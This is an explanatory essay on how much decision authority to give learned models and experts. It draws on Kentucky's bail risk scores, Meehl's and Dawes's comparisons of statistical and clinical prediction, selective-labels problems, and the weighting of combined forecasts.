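# How Much Authority to Give Learned Models in High-Stakes Decisions

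## What it means to give a model authority over a decision

A learned model is a rule for predicting or recommending whose parameters somebody has fitted to data. It may be a regression with nine inputs or a large language model. Courts use learned models to estimate whether a defendant will come back for trial, lenders to estimate whether a borrower will repay, and hospitals to pick out patients at risk of harming themselves. In each of these places someone has to settle how far the output determines what happens next, and that degree is the model's authority. It runs from advice that an official may ignore to a decision that nobody reviews. (A formal model is the wider category: any explicit rule or set of equations, including those that economists at a central bank derive from theory.)

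### One decision, four degrees of authority

In August 2018, police in Fayette County, Kentucky, arrested a man on drug, gun and traffic charges, and a district judge had to decide whether to release him before trial. She set bail at $7,500, which he could not pay, and he spent the next 83 days in jail, as McKay recounts in *Who decides?* (2025).

A bail decision is largely a prediction about whether the defendant will return to court and stay out of trouble until then. Kentucky has scored defendants on this since 1976. The version in use from March 2011 to July 2013 had twelve yes-or-no questions. A new charge while another case was pending added 7 points, a history of drug or alcohol abuse added 2, and a prior felony conviction added 1. Totals of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. The state's current tool, the Public Safety Assessment, is a very simple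 learned model. It adds up whole-number weights on nine factors, and its developers took those weights from a regression on 750,000 observations, according to Albright (2025) in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*.

Before June 2011, the model only advised judges. They saw a risk level with no suggestion about what to do with it, and they had full discretion to decide against the score. That spring, about 90% of cases were rated low or moderate risk, and judges released the defendant without money bail in 32% of those.

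A June 2011 law made release the default. In FindLaw's version of the statute, current as of January 2025, a court "shall order" a low-risk defendant released on a promise to return, with no money paid up front. The same rule applies to moderate-risk defendants, but the court must also consider conditions such as GPS monitoring. A judge can still set money bail, because the court determines the defendant's risk level and must weigh the score alongside other statutory factors. Such a departure from the model's recommendation is called an override.

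Since January 2017 Kentucky has also run a partial delegation, where delegation means giving a model or a person the right to decide a class of cases. Pretrial staff must release low- and moderate-risk defendants facing non-violent, non-sexual misdemeanour charges, and no judge takes part. For everyone else, staff must call a judge within 24 hours of booking (Darcy 2026, *Kentucky Pretrial Services Overview*). The protocol sorts cases by charge and risk level, which is cruder than deferral, where a case goes to a person because the model is likely to do worse on it. Deferral requires an estimate of the model's error on the case at hand, which a charge sheet does not provide.

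Under full delegation, people would be released if they scored below 14 and kept in jail otherwise, with nobody looking at the file. Kentucky's present procedure delegates much less than this. Albright puts full delegation at the far end of her spectrum of decision systems. She points out that researchers often compare it with judges working unaided, although people usually keep the final decision even where an algorithm is present.

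Her more useful distinction is between a prediction and a recommendation. "Moderate risk" does not imply "release". Somebody has to decide what to recommend at each level of risk, and the same predictions are compatible with many different recommendations. When Kentucky's legislature extended the release default to everyone below 14 points, it made a judgement about how much risk to accept, which fitting a model could not have produced. So some of the authority that seems to be the model's belongs to whoever set the threshold.

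### Formal and effective authority

The right to make a decision and control over it can belong to different parties. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) gives the standard account of this distinction. Formal authority is the right to decide, while real authority, also called effective authority, is control over what happens.

In their model a principal and a subordinate both look for a good project. The principal finds out which project is best for her with probability *E*, and the subordinate finds out what the projects are worth with probability *e*. Both can raise their chances by working harder, at a cost. If the principal knows, she picks her own favourite, worth *B*. If only the subordinate knows, she approves his proposal, since a blind choice of her own could turn out much worse. His favourite is worth α*B* to her on average, where α is at most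 1 and measures how well their interests match. Before the cost of her effort, then, she expects

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*.

The second term covers the cases where she holds formal authority but he holds effective authority. Those cases become more common when *E* falls, and Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the things that lower it.

Although judges decide bail in minutes, those in Kentucky did not rubber-stamp the risk score. They kept formal authority over the decision and most of the effective authority. The American Constitution Society (2018) reported that the median judge granted release without money bail to only 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants, and so overrode the default of release about two thirds of the time. The release rate for these defendants rose by four percentage points, from 63% to 67%, but would have risen by 37 points if judges had followed the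 default in every case.

The default still changed judges' decisions. In June 2011 the recommendation was introduced but the scoring stayed the same, so Albright compared low- and moderate-risk cases, which received the recommendation, with high-risk cases, which did not. Decisions to forgo money bail rose by 50% in the first group. Part of that increase could have come from judges who had ignored the score until the law required them to consider it. To check, she examined cases near the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not, and estimated that judges had already been using risk levels in about 80% of cases. That left an effect of 30–40% for the recommendation alone in cases near the high-risk cut-off. She attributes this effect to blame, since a judge who releases someone on a recommendation shares the responsibility if it goes badly.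 The data are consistent with that explanation but do not show judges' motives directly.

The 50% rise and the four-point rise are compatible because they measure different outcomes. Albright counted decisions not to require money bail, while the four-point figure covers release by any route, including by paying bail. Roughly a third of these defendants were spared money bail before the 50% rise, so about half still faced it afterward.

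The opposite failure occurs when a person keeps the right to decide but loses control of the decision. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn of oversight that makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it, which creates an illusion of human control. To intervene, a person must understand that something is wrong and have the power to change it. A law that requires a human reviewer gives that person formal authority but guarantees neither the understanding nor the power. Even when the reviewer has the power to intervene, automation bias, which is accepting a machine's output with less checking than one would otherwise do, can make the review ineffective.

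Formal authority also affects how much effort people put into informing themselves. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, add an AI system to Aghion and Tirole's model. The system identifies the best option for the principal with probability *E*, without effort, and a human agent chooses how much effort to spend informing himself. If the human decides, his effort matters whenever he would prefer his own choice to the system's, but if the system decides, his effort matters only when the system fails to find an option. Suppose *E* is 0.8, the human gets half as much from the system's choice as from his own favourite, and his cost of effort is a simple quadratic. He then informs himself with probability 0.6 when he holds the decision and 0.2 when the system does. This is a theoretical result with illustrative numbers, and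 real judges or doctors may have professional reasons to keep looking. Still, the effect matters because people often hold private information, meaning relevant facts available to them but not to the model, and a person who has stopped looking will not contribute any.

### Four kinds of uncertainty

How much authority a model should have depends partly on how it might be wrong. Suppose 20% of released defendants with a certain score miss a court date.

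Some of the uncertainty is chance in the outcome. Suppose a model gives each defendant in a group a 20% probability of missing court, and one in five of them does. The model is well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, but even someone who knew the 20% exactly could not tell which defendants would miss court. More records of the same kind do not help. A new type of information might, such as whether a defendant has a way to get to the courthouse, because what counts as chance depends on the information available to the model.

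The parameters are uncertain too, since the 20% is an estimate. Its standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 100), or 4 percentage points, with 100 past defendants, and 0.4 points with 10,000. More data reliably reduces this kind of uncertainty, and with 750,000 observations it should be small for common types of case, though rare combinations of traits can still have few observations.

The form of the model is a harder problem. Kentucky's 2011 score added 7 points for a pending case whatever the other answers were. If a pending case matters a great deal for people who have skipped court before and hardly at all for others, no purely additive score can capture that. More data will only bring the points closer to the best additive approximation, which is still wrong. Data can expose the fault if someone looks for it and tries a richer form, but only where there are outcomes to check against. Kentucky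 learns whether a defendant would have come back to court only if a judge or the protocol releases him. Outcomes therefore appear only for cases decided one way, which is known as the selective labels problem. A million more records from released defendants would provide little information about the people judges detained.

Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, point out that classical decision theory assumes the true state of the world is on a list of possible states, without explaining how to draw up that list. They propose treating states as possible to different degrees and adding a residual state for whatever the list omits. A fitted model has such a list built in, consisting of all the parameter values its form allows. Model uncertainty is doubt about whether the form and the parameters are right, as distinct from chance in the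 outcome.

Lastly, the world can change after fitting. If a court began sending text-message reminders and more defendants turned up, a score fitted to earlier years would overstate the risk. The change may be gradual (parameter drift) or abrupt and lasting (structural change). Using past outcomes to predict later ones requires an assumption that Dominitz and Manski, writing about policy evaluation, call time invariance, which means that nothing else that determines the outcome has changed between the two dates. They regard such assumptions as strong and often unrealistic. Adding more old data makes the problem worse, if anything, because it narrows the error bars around a number that no longer applies. Only data from after the change help, and some mistakes will already have occurred by the time those data are available.

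### What makes a decision high-stakes

People use "high-stakes" loosely. Four features of a decision affect how much authority a model should have over it, and bail decisions have all four to some extent.

The stakes of a decision depend partly on how much harm it can cause and whether that harm can be undone. Even a few days in jail can cost someone a job, and McKay notes that detention also makes conviction more likely, because people in jail are more inclined to plead guilty. Wrongly releasing someone can lead to a new victim. A bank can unblock a wrongly blocked card payment within the hour, but nobody can give back 83 days spent in jail.

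Feedback may also be slow or missing. As McKay describes, a judge's mistake comes to light only when a lenient decision goes wrong, and the same is true for a lender who approves a loan. Nobody finds out which detained defendants would have returned to court or which rejected applicants would have repaid. This pushes officials towards harshness. It also means that an institution could give a model wide authority for years without ever collecting evidence of when it was too harsh.

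Officials may also have a duty to give reasons to the person affected, which Kentucky has imposed selectively. Under the rule in force from July 2012, as given in Justia's *Section 218A.135*, a court must release a defendant without money bail on drug charges for which a conviction may lead to presumptive probation, unless it finds a flight risk or a danger. If it refuses release on those grounds, it must give its reasons in a written order. The written-reasons clause in the general bail statute covers only a refusal to let defendants work off their bail at $100 for each day in jail, so it does not apply to every override of the release default. Where a duty to give reasons applies, it limits which models can be given much authority. An official can see the grounds for a score based on twelve questions, but COMPAS, another pretrial tool, has hundreds of inputs, and Albright describes it as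 a black box.

### Why "human or machine" is too coarse a question

Kentucky's release protocol divides authority over bail between a model and judges by type of case and type of error, so asking whether a person or a model should decide misses most of what the state has chosen. A misdemeanour defendant at moderate risk is released based on the score and the charge, while a felony defendant with the same score waits for a judge. The score can get a person released without a judge's involvement, but it cannot by itself keep anyone in jail. A judge must therefore agree before an overestimate of risk keeps a defendant in jail, but nobody checks for an underestimate before an automatic release. A state more worried about wrongful release could use the same model, with the same accuracy, to detain defendants automatically and require a judge's approval to release them.

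A model's authority can also change over time. In April 2020, early in the Covid pandemic, Kentucky's Supreme Court extended automatic release to non-violent, non-sexual Class D felonies, the lowest felony class, for defendants whose assessed risk of new criminal activity was not high. The amended order was to run until May 31, according to the Kentucky Court of Justice's *Supreme Court amends emergency release schedule* (2020). Its purpose, according to Dudgeon, Blair and Darcy's *Kentucky Court of Justice Response to COVID 19*, was to protect the health of the courts' partners and of people in county jails. Relying on the score in more cases was justified because detention had become more dangerous, not because anyone claimed the risk assessment had become more accurate.

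An extension with an end date needs a fallback, the validated procedure that takes over when someone withdraws the model's authority. Here the fallback is the telephone call to a judge. Under the procedure in Darcy's slides, staff who can't reach a judge within 24 hours log the attempts, flag the file and try again at the next available time. The defendant presumably stays in jail until they reach one.

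## How accurate models are compared with experts

Kentucky falls back on judges, which makes sense only if they predict about as well as the score or know things it leaves out. Researchers have compared professionals' predictions with those of simple formulas since the parole studies of the 1920s. The formulas have usually done as well or better, but their advantage is often small and depends on conditions that many decisions do not meet.

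### Clinical against statistical prediction

The psychologist Paul Meehl collected the early studies in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. In clinical prediction, a person reads the information and forms a judgement. In statistical prediction (also called mechanical or actuarial), a formula or table that a clerk could apply turns the information into a forecast. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces Meehl's tally of 16 to 20 relevant studies, depending on how strictly one selects them. In all but one, the statistical predictions were about as good as the clinicians' or better. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* later corrected how that exception had been scored.

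One of the studies Meehl reviewed followed 162 students who entered the University of Minnesota in 1939. To predict their first-term grades, a clerk entered each student's high-school rank and aptitude score into a regression equation fitted to an earlier group. The university's counsellors had the same two numbers, as well as further tests, an eight-page form, notes from a preliminary interview and an interview of their own. The clerk's forecasts correlated 0.45 with the men's grades and 0.70 with the women's, while the counsellors' forecasts correlated 0.35 and 0.69. The differences were not statistically significant, so the counsellors' additional information did not make their forecasts measurably more accurate than the clerk's.

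A study of 1,000 paroles from three Illinois prisons involves decisions closer to bail. The sociologist Ernest Burgess counted how many of 21 factors were for or against each prisoner. When two prison psychiatrists predicted that a parole would succeed, they were right 85% and 80% of the time, compared with 76% for the count. When they predicted failure, they were right only 30% and 51% of the time, compared with 69%. The psychiatrists could set cases aside as doubtful while the count covered everyone, which gives the psychiatrists an advantage in this comparison. But Burgess was scoring past cases whose outcomes he already had, which may give the count an advantage.

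Meehl thought it was too early to make a general claim that formulas are better than clinicians. He knew little about how skilled the clinicians in the studies were, and some of the studies tested a formula on the same cases used to set its weights. Nearly all the studies were about predicting recovery from psychosis, reoffending or success in training.

The later evidence mostly supports him, though by a smaller margin than people often suppose. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a 2000 meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, pooled 136 studies of health and behaviour and found mechanical prediction about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, mechanical prediction was substantially better in 33–47% of studies, and clinicians were substantially better in 6–16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate, but clinicians cost much more. Clinicians did relatively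 worse when they had interview material, which fits the Minnesota result.

### Why even crude formulas do well

A formula can predict well without good weights. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) calls a linear model "proper" if its weights were chosen to fit the outcome as closely as possible, and "improper" otherwise. In one example, from Dawes's own department, psychology faculty at the University of Oregon rated 111 graduate students some years after admission. A regression on test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college correlated 0.38 with those ratings on cases it had not been fitted to. Standardising the three variables and adding them with equal weights gave a correlation of 0.48.

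The admissions committee's own ratings had a correlation of only 0.19, but Dawes could use just 23 of the students for that figure because the committee's rating scale had changed slightly from year to year. With 23 students, the standard error on such a correlation is about 0.2, so the Oregon case alone is weak evidence about the committee. The pattern across several studies is more convincing. The table gives correlations between predictions and outcomes in five data sets that Dawes reports.

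| Outcome | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades, predicted by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Grades, predicted by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
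| Value of drawn ellipses, set by a formula | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

A "model of the judge" is a regression fitted to the judge's own predictions, with no information about the real outcomes. It predicted those outcomes better than the judge it imitated in all five data sets. The obvious explanation is that a rule applies the same weights every time, while a person's judgement shifts with mood, fatigue and the previous case. Suppose the stable part of an expert's judgement correlates 0.50 with the outcome, but two judgements of the same file by the same expert correlate only 0.64 with each other. If the variation is pure noise, the expert's actual predictions will correlate 0.50 × √0.64 = 0.40 with the outcome. Differences between experts add more inconsistency, because an applicant's result then depends on which expert reads the file.

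Dawes and Corrigan drew 10,000 sets of random weights for each data set, fixing only whether each variable counted for or against. On average, these weights predicted about as well as the models of the judges. So the judges' particular weights added little, and most of the value came from knowing which variables to use and whether each counted for or against, then applying them consistently.

Weights matter so little because quite different sets of them rank cases in much the same order. If *X* and *Y* are uncorrelated and on the same scale, the scores *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y* still correlate 0.80. Adding variables together also helps, even without any fitting. If *k* standardised variables correlate *r* with the outcome on average, and ρ with one another, their plain sum correlates

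*kr* / √(*k* + *k*(*k* − 1)ρ)

with the outcome. Three variables with *r* = 0.30 and ρ = 0.20 reach 0.44 together. Fitted weights can improve on this, but Dawes put the amount of data required at 15 to 20 cases per variable before a regression beats equal weights on new cases. That is no obstacle for a bail score fitted to 750,000 observations. A hospital with 60 past cases of a rare complication and ten candidate risk factors would probably do better to count the risk factors.

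Experts are still needed. Dawes describes a study in which doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long patients survived, but a regression that combined the features they had coded did predict survival. The doctors knew what to look for, and someone without their training could not have coded the slides.

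Dawes knew of one published study in which models of judges did not beat the judges they imitated. Libby asked 43 loan officers to predict which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers classified 74% of the firms correctly, and the models of the officers 72%. After Goldberg rescaled some badly skewed financial ratios, 72% of the models beat the officers they imitated. Because rescaling reversed the result, the difference between officers and models was probably small in either direction. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% of the firms correctly, and only nine of the 43 officers did better.

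The way these studies score predictions also favors the formulas. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, points out that Meehl's problems have a small set of possible outcomes and machine-readable data, and that researchers judge the predictions only on average. Under those conditions, it is hard for a person to beat a formula. Suppose 80 of every 100 defendants with a certain record come back to court. A rule that predicts "returns" for all of them is right 80% of the time. An official who tries to pick out the other 20 from the same record, and in effect picks at random, is right only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). As long as those frequencies still hold, the official can beat the rule on average only by using information that is not in the record.

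### The broken leg

Meehl himself supplied the standard argument for letting an expert depart from a rule. Suppose an equation gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then someone learns that he has just broken his leg. Broken legs are too rare for the equation to include, so whoever knows about the injury has private information that the equation lacks. No sensible person would then stick with the 90%.

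Dawes, Faust and Meehl accepted in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that such cases exist, but replied that clinicians find too many of them. When clinicians could override the formula, they introduced more errors than they fixed. Each override of a yes-or-no prediction either fixes an error or creates one, so overrides improve accuracy only if the rule is wrong in more than half of the cases the expert picks. If a rule is right in 800 cases out of 1,000 and an expert overrides it in 100 chosen at random, she would fix 20 errors and create 80. If she is twice as good as chance at spotting the rule's mistakes, she would fix 40 and create 60, and accuracy would still fall from 80% to 78%.

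The break-even point moves if one kind of error does much more harm than the other, so a doctor may reasonably accept a lower success rate for overrides that err towards caution. Meehl had little evidence on overrides, but what he had was unfavourable to the experts. In a study of 543 college entrants, counsellors who knew the statistical prediction tended to be less accurate than the prediction, though the result was of borderline significance. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

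The broken leg is persuasive because anyone can check it and its effect is almost certain. Most reasons people give for setting a formula aside are weaker. Dawes mentions a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor that dropped a formula for telling neurosis from psychosis because it made obvious errors, although as far as he knew nobody had ever found a clinician who did better. Obvious errors are easy to remember, and the hospital had no comparable record of its clinicians' mistakes.

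### New York bail and the missing outcomes

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) made a much larger comparison, using court records for about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. The model used each defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, but not race. It combined many small decision trees, so it was not limited to adding up points. State law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would not return to court, so the main outcome was failure to appear.

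The judges released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the model ranked as riskiest, and 56% of those released failed to appear. Kleinberg and colleagues simulated releasing as many people as the judges had, but chose them by predicted risk, and failures to appear fell by about 25%. Alternatively, choosing by predicted risk could reduce the number of people jailed by about 42% with no rise in failures to appear. Both reductions are simulated, since no judge in the data had seen the model's predictions, and they depend on assumptions about how many jailed defendants would have failed to appear if released.

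In a hypothetical group of 100 defendants with identical records, judges release 60, and 12 of those (20%) fail to appear. The other 40 go to jail. A model fitted to the released defendants assigns a 20% risk to everyone with this record, which implies that eight of the 40 would have failed to appear if released. But the judges may have jailed those 40 for a reason that isn't in the file, such as a remark in the courtroom about leaving the state, and 20 of them might have failed to appear. Based on the records alone, the number could be anywhere from 0 to 40, so releasing all 100 could result in anywhere from 12 to 52 failures. A researcher who estimates 20 failures in total is assuming that the judges had no useful information that the model lacked. Selective labels are a particular problem when comparing models with experts, because the missing outcomes are the evidence needed to show that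 the experts' private information was useful.

Researchers can avoid guessing what jailed defendants would have done if released by testing the model only on decisions to jail more people. Which judge a New York defendant gets depends largely on the court's calendar, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Suppose lenient judges release 90 out of 100 defendants and strict judges release 80. The researcher takes the 90 whom the lenient judges released, whose outcomes are all known, and has the model choose ten to jail. The researcher then compares failures among the remaining 80 with failures among the 80 whom the strict judges released.

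The model came out ahead on this test too. The comparison between judges shows that the model chooses better than strict judges whom to jail next, but not whether it would be safe to release people whom even lenient judges jail. It is still firmer evidence than the 25% and 42% figures, for which Kleinberg and colleagues had to fill in missing outcomes from defendants with similar records. They therefore also checked how those gains would change if jailed defendants were riskier than their records suggested.

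*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) also uses differences between judges, to estimate how all defendants would behave if released, including those in jail. The more lenient a judge is, the closer the average behaviour of the people they release is to that of all defendants. The paper extends this trend to an imaginary judge who releases everyone, which assumes the trend continues past the most lenient real judge. It found that an algorithm trained on New York data recommended release for white defendants at a rate 8 percentage points higher than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct, although its training data did not include race. Kleinberg and colleagues had reported that their model could lower the share of Black and Hispanic people in jail. Both findings can be true, because a model may treat equally risky people unequally,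 but less so than the judges it replaces.

The older studies had missing outcomes too. Dawes acknowledged that a department can follow up only the students it accepts. If a committee admits only the people it rates highly, its ratings will vary little among those admitted, which by itself lowers the ratings' correlation with later success. This may explain some of the Oregon committee's poor performance.

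### When the model predicts the wrong thing

A second difficulty, raised by Kleinberg and colleagues, is that judges may care about more than the outcome a model predicts. A defendant who misses the bus and one who flees the state have both failed to appear, but a judge may think only the one who fled belongs in jail. If so, a judge who accepts more missed court dates may be pursuing a different aim, but the comparison will count the missed dates as prediction errors.

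*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) shows how much the choice of outcome to predict can affect which patients get help. It examines a learned model that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The hospitals wanted to find the patients with the greatest need, but the model predicted how much each patient would cost, because insurers record costs in detail and nobody records need directly. The model predicted costs well, but the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of patients picked for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

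Testing the model's accuracy would not have revealed this, even with a larger sample, because the model predicted cost accurately. Someone needed a reason to compare the scores with a different measure, in this case the number of active chronic conditions. A nurse who ignored the score because a patient seemed sicker than it implied could have been right about the patient's need but looked wrong when judged by cost.

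Sometimes it helps to settle the goals before anyone makes predictions. Dawes describes a 1974 dispute in Denver over which bullet the police should use. Both sides had hired ballistics experts and were arguing for or against particular bullets. Two psychologists, Hammond and Adelman, asked the policymakers what a bullet should do. They said it should stop an attacker from firing back, avoid serious injury and spare bystanders. The ballistics experts then rated each bullet on those three measures. The policymakers could not agree on how to weight the measures, so Hammond and Adelman weighted them equally and found a bullet with more stopping power and less risk of injury than the one in use. The city council accepted it. A better compromise won't always be available, but the experts could find this one only after they had stopped arguing about policy.

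### Language models against professionals

Meehl's formulas needed a person to turn each case into numbers. Large language models, trained on enormous amounts of text, can read the case notes directly, which relaxes one of the conditions Recht lists. Researchers can also now compare models with professionals on tasks that could not be done with a points score, and so far they have done this mostly in medicine.

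*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises in which a doctor or model starts from a short summary and has to ask for the history and test results. A Microsoft system built on OpenAI's o3 model correctly diagnosed 80% of cases, while experienced generalist physicians averaged 20%. These were written cases, which the journal publishes because they are unusual, and the physicians worked without search engines or colleagues. The fourfold gap therefore cannot be assumed to hold in a clinic where most patients have common complaints and a doctor can call a specialist.

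The difference is smaller with real patients. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) compared OpenAI's o1 model with two senior physicians on the records of fewer than 100 patients from a Boston hospital's emergency department. Using the information on file at triage, the model gave the correct or a very close diagnosis in about two thirds of cases, and the physicians did so in roughly half. The gap narrowed as more test results came in. Other doctors graded the answers without knowing which came from the model. Nobody's treatment depended on the answers. The physicians worked only from the written record, which made the comparison with the model fair but left out the private information that a doctor at the bedside would have.

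In law, it can be unclear what would make a decision accurate. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an invented war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The versions of the case varied in how sympathetic the defendant was and whether precedent supported the lower court. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, while sympathy swayed the judges. Whether that makes GPT-4o the better judge depends on what judges are for. The experiment can measure how far the model and the judges differ but not which is more accurate, because no later event, like a missed court date or a biopsy result, would show who was right.

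OpenAI has since replaced all three models, and newer ones would probably score higher on the same tests. Higher scores would not settle how a court should grade an appeal or show how a model performs once conditions change. Every comparison of this kind assumes that new cases resemble the old ones. Kleinberg and colleagues tested their model on cases held back from fitting, which guards against weights that fit only the original sample, but held-back cases from the same few years come from the same courts under the same laws. In January 2020, New York ended money bail for most misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, and a score fitted to defendants from 2008 to 2013 had never been tested on the people judges released after the change.

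## When handing the decision to a model pays

An institution should let a model decide a class of cases when the model's expected loss on those cases is lower than the expert's. Expected loss is the harm from each error multiplied by its probability, summed over all possible errors. Counting errors is not enough, because one severe error can do more harm than many minor ones.

Suppose an expert makes 100 errors in every 1,000 cases, each causing 1 unit of harm. A model makes 60 errors of that size and one that causes 100 units, such as sending home a patient who then dies. The model makes fewer errors but causes 160 units of harm, compared with the expert's 100. Delegation would reduce harm only if the model made its large error less than once in 2,500 cases, and it takes a lot of data to establish that. Even if the true rate were one in 1,000, a trial of 1,000 cases would have a 37% chance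 of containing no large error. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 2,500, the institution would need about 7,500 cases without a large error, far more than the 304 cases on which Microsoft's diagnosis system was tested.

The expert's expected loss includes the harm from delay as well as from errors. A Kentucky defendant who waits a day for a judge to answer the phone loses that day even if the judge then decides correctly.

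### Authority as a weight between two forecasts

When a decision depends on a number, such as next year's inflation or the chance that a borrower defaults, an institution can take a weighted average of the model's forecast and the expert's. The model's weight measures its authority, from 0 (the institution ignores it) to 1 (full delegation). Bates and Granger showed in 1969 how to find the weight that minimises the variance of the combined forecast's error, as the review *Forecast combinations* (2022) recounts.

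Call the model's error variance *M*, the expert's *X*, and the covariance of their errors *C*. The covariance is large when the two tend to be wrong in the same direction on the same cases. If neither forecast is too high or too low on average, a weight *w* on the model gives a combined error variance of

*w*²*M* + (1 − *w*)²*X* + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*C*.

This is smallest where its slope is zero, that is, where 2*wM* − 2(1 − *w*)*X* + 2(1 − 2*w*)*C* = 0. Solving for *w* gives

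*w* = (*X* − *C*) / (*M* + *X* − 2*C*).

Suppose the model's error variance is 4, the expert's is 9, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The covariance is 0.5 × 2 × 3 = 3, so the best weight on the model is (9 − 3) / (4 + 9 − 6) = 6/7, and the combined variance is 3.86. The expert is much less accurate than the model, but giving the expert a small weight still helps because their errors sometimes offset each other. The benefit depends on the correlation. If the errors were uncorrelated, the best combination would have a variance of 2.77. If the correlation were 2/3, the expert's best weight would be zero.

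Someone who combines the two forecasts intuitively may ignore the correlation between their errors. He would then put a weight of 9/13 on the model and get a variance of 4.05, slightly worse than the model alone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) proves a related result. Keeping people involved would always help if they combined their own information with the AI's perfectly, but if they neglect the overlap between the two, the AI does better alone once its capability exceeds a certain level. When the overlap is severe, that level is the human's own capability. The proof assumes that people neglect the overlap, so an institution would still have to measure how its own staff combine their information with the AI's.

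The best weight also goes out of date. Suppose conditions change and the model's error variance rises to 16, while the expert's stays at 9 and the correlation at 0.5, so the covariance is now 6. An institution that keeps the old weight of 6/7 on the model has a combined variance of 13.4, which is worse than the 9 it would get from the expert alone. The new best weight is 3/13, which gives 8.3. Equal weights would have given 4.75 before the change and 9.25 after it. If the institution thinks there is more than about an 18% chance of such a change, and that it won't notice in time, equal weights would be the better choice from the start.

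Minimising variance is a reasonable aim only if the cost of an error grows with its square and is the same in both directions. Neither holds for bail, where jailing someone needlessly and releasing someone dangerous are different harms. According to *Forecast combinations*, Elliott and Timmermann showed in 2004 that the best weights depend strongly on how lopsided the costs are and how skewed the errors are. A model with rare large errors in the costly direction should therefore get less weight than minimising variance would give it.

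### Why estimated weights often do no better than equal ones

In the example, the institution knew the variances and the covariance, but in practice it has to estimate them from past errors. Weights based on these estimates often do worse than a plain average. In 2004 Stock and Watson called this the forecast combination puzzle.

*Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) gives Smith and Wallis's explanation that estimating the weights adds error. If the best weights are close to equal, a plain average loses very little accuracy, and the estimation error can easily be larger than that loss. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) points out that the estimates can be so unstable that they are often further from the best weights than equal weights are.

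An institution can use the formula for the combined variance to work out how much data it needs before estimating the weight is better than using equal weights. A weight that is off by *d* adds *d*²(*M* + *X* − 2*C*) to the variance. In the original example, equal weights are off by 0.36, which adds 0.89. Estimating the weight from *n* past cases adds roughly the best achievable variance divided by *n*, or 3.86/*n*, so estimating is better after about half a dozen cases. If the model is only slightly better than the expert, with a variance of 8 against the expert's 9 and the same correlation, the best weight is 0.56 and equal weights add just 0.03. The institution then needs more than 200 past cases before estimating is better. Those cases must all come from a period in which the variances stayed the same, and their outcomes must be known. A lender doesn't have outcomes for the applicants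 it turned down.

More forecasts make the problem worse. *High-dimensional point forecast combinations for emergency department demand* (2025) combines 16 models of how many patients will arrive at a hospital, and their forecasts have 16 variances and 120 covariances. The paper's methods include a common shortcut, which is to ignore the covariances and give more weight to forecasts with smaller past errors. The paper describes equal weights as "often very challenging to beat".

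Smith and Wallis's explanation assumes that the best weight is exactly one half, but *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) cites mounting evidence that the puzzle extends to other cases. Still, *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) considers equal performance a plausible default assumption when an institution has no firm evidence about which forecast is better. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) suggests correcting the combined forecast for its own past errors, because correcting each forecast separately requires estimating many more quantities.

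### Private information and different aims

Weighting forecasts works badly when an expert wants a different result from the decision-maker. An official who knows that his forecast counts for one seventh can raise the combined forecast by one point by adding seven points to his own. Economists have studied this as a delegation problem between a principal, who has the right to decide, and an agent, who knows more about the case but has somewhat different aims.

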